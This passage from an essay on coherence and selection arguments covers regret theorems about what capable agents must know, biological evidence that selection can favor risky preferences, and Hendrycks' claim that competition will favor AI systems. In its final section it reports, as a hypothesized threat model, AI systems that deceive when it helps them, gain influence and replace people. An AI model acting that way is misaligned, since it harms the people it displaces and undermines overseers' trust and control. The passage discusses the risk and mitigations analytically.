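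*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves theorems of this kind about what a successful agent must represent. The agent has to bet on whether an action will lead to a certain result often or rarely. Its regret is the fraction by which its success rate falls short of the best possible rate. Suppose the right bet succeeds 80 percent of the time and the wrong one 20 percent. An agent that picks the wrong bet one time in ten succeeds 74 percent of the time, so its regret is 1 − 74/80, or 7.5 percent. Conversely, an agent with a regret of 7.5 percent can't be picking the wrong bet more than one time in ten.

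Now give the agent many such bets, each with a different threshold for what counts as "often". If its average regret is low, its bets must switch from one side to the other near the true probability. An observer can therefore recover the probabilities from the bets. With n trials per bet, the average error in the recovered probabilities is at most about

t/√n + (average regret)/c

where t and c depend on how clear-cut a bet must be before the calculation relies on it. For bets in which the better side wins at least 80 percent of the time, t is 2 and c is 0.75. With 400 trials and an average regret of 3 percent, the error is at most about 0.14. With a single trial per bet, the agent needs no accurate model. Nayebi also covers agents that see only part of their surroundings and shows that they need memory that tells apart histories with different futures.

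These theorems reveal more about an agent's internal workings than either older argument does, and they don't assume that it is perfectly rational. But they concern what the agent knows rather than what it wants, and they hold only for the tasks on which it does well. Nayebi writes that no theorem of this kind can prove that an agent must distinguish states that its goals never test. The swans in a constant habitat illustrate the same limit, since a swan whose tastes matched r only at the usual split did as well there as one whose tastes matched r everywhere.

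Biologists have become more skeptical that selection favors coherence as such. *Factors Modulating the Occurrence of the Selective-Value Effect in Tufted Capuchin Monkeys* (2025) says that natural selection "does not operate under principles of coherence" and suggests that choices that look irrational may be adaptive. *Evolutionary selection pressures give rise to risky preferences in value-based decision-making* (2026) finds in a model that risky preferences can become competitive as selection grows stronger.

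Selection can favor risk. In a hypothetical contest, ten animals compete and only the one with the most food breeds. Nine gather a safe 10 units each, and the tenth takes an even chance of 18 units or nothing, which averages 9. The gambler breeds half the time, while each of the others breeds about 6 percent of the time. Its preferences can be coherent, but its average energy intake is the lowest in the group.

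### Selection among AI systems

Most of these writers on coherence ask whether advanced AI systems will be dangerous maximizers. Thornley thinks money pumps give little reason to expect this, Shah thinks the case has to rest on other arguments, and Grace sees at least a weak push in that direction. In "Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans" (2023), Dan Hendrycks argued, without relying on coherence, that competing companies and armed forces will adopt whichever AI systems give them an advantage, and that these systems will tend to replace people, deceive when it helps them and gain influence.

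This argument is closer to Lotka's than to the money pump, because the pressure comes from rivals and the systems need not have consistent preferences. As in Lotka's argument, winning does not imply maximizing. A system that spreads has beaten only the alternatives that developers tried, and like tall wheat it may leave the whole population worse off. But developers choose which systems to copy and can judge them by their effects on everyone, as the Estonian researchers did when they kept seed from whole plots. Hendrycks therefore recommends shaping the systems' motives, restricting what they can do and building institutions that reward cooperation. Whether developers can choose this way depends on how hard they are competing.
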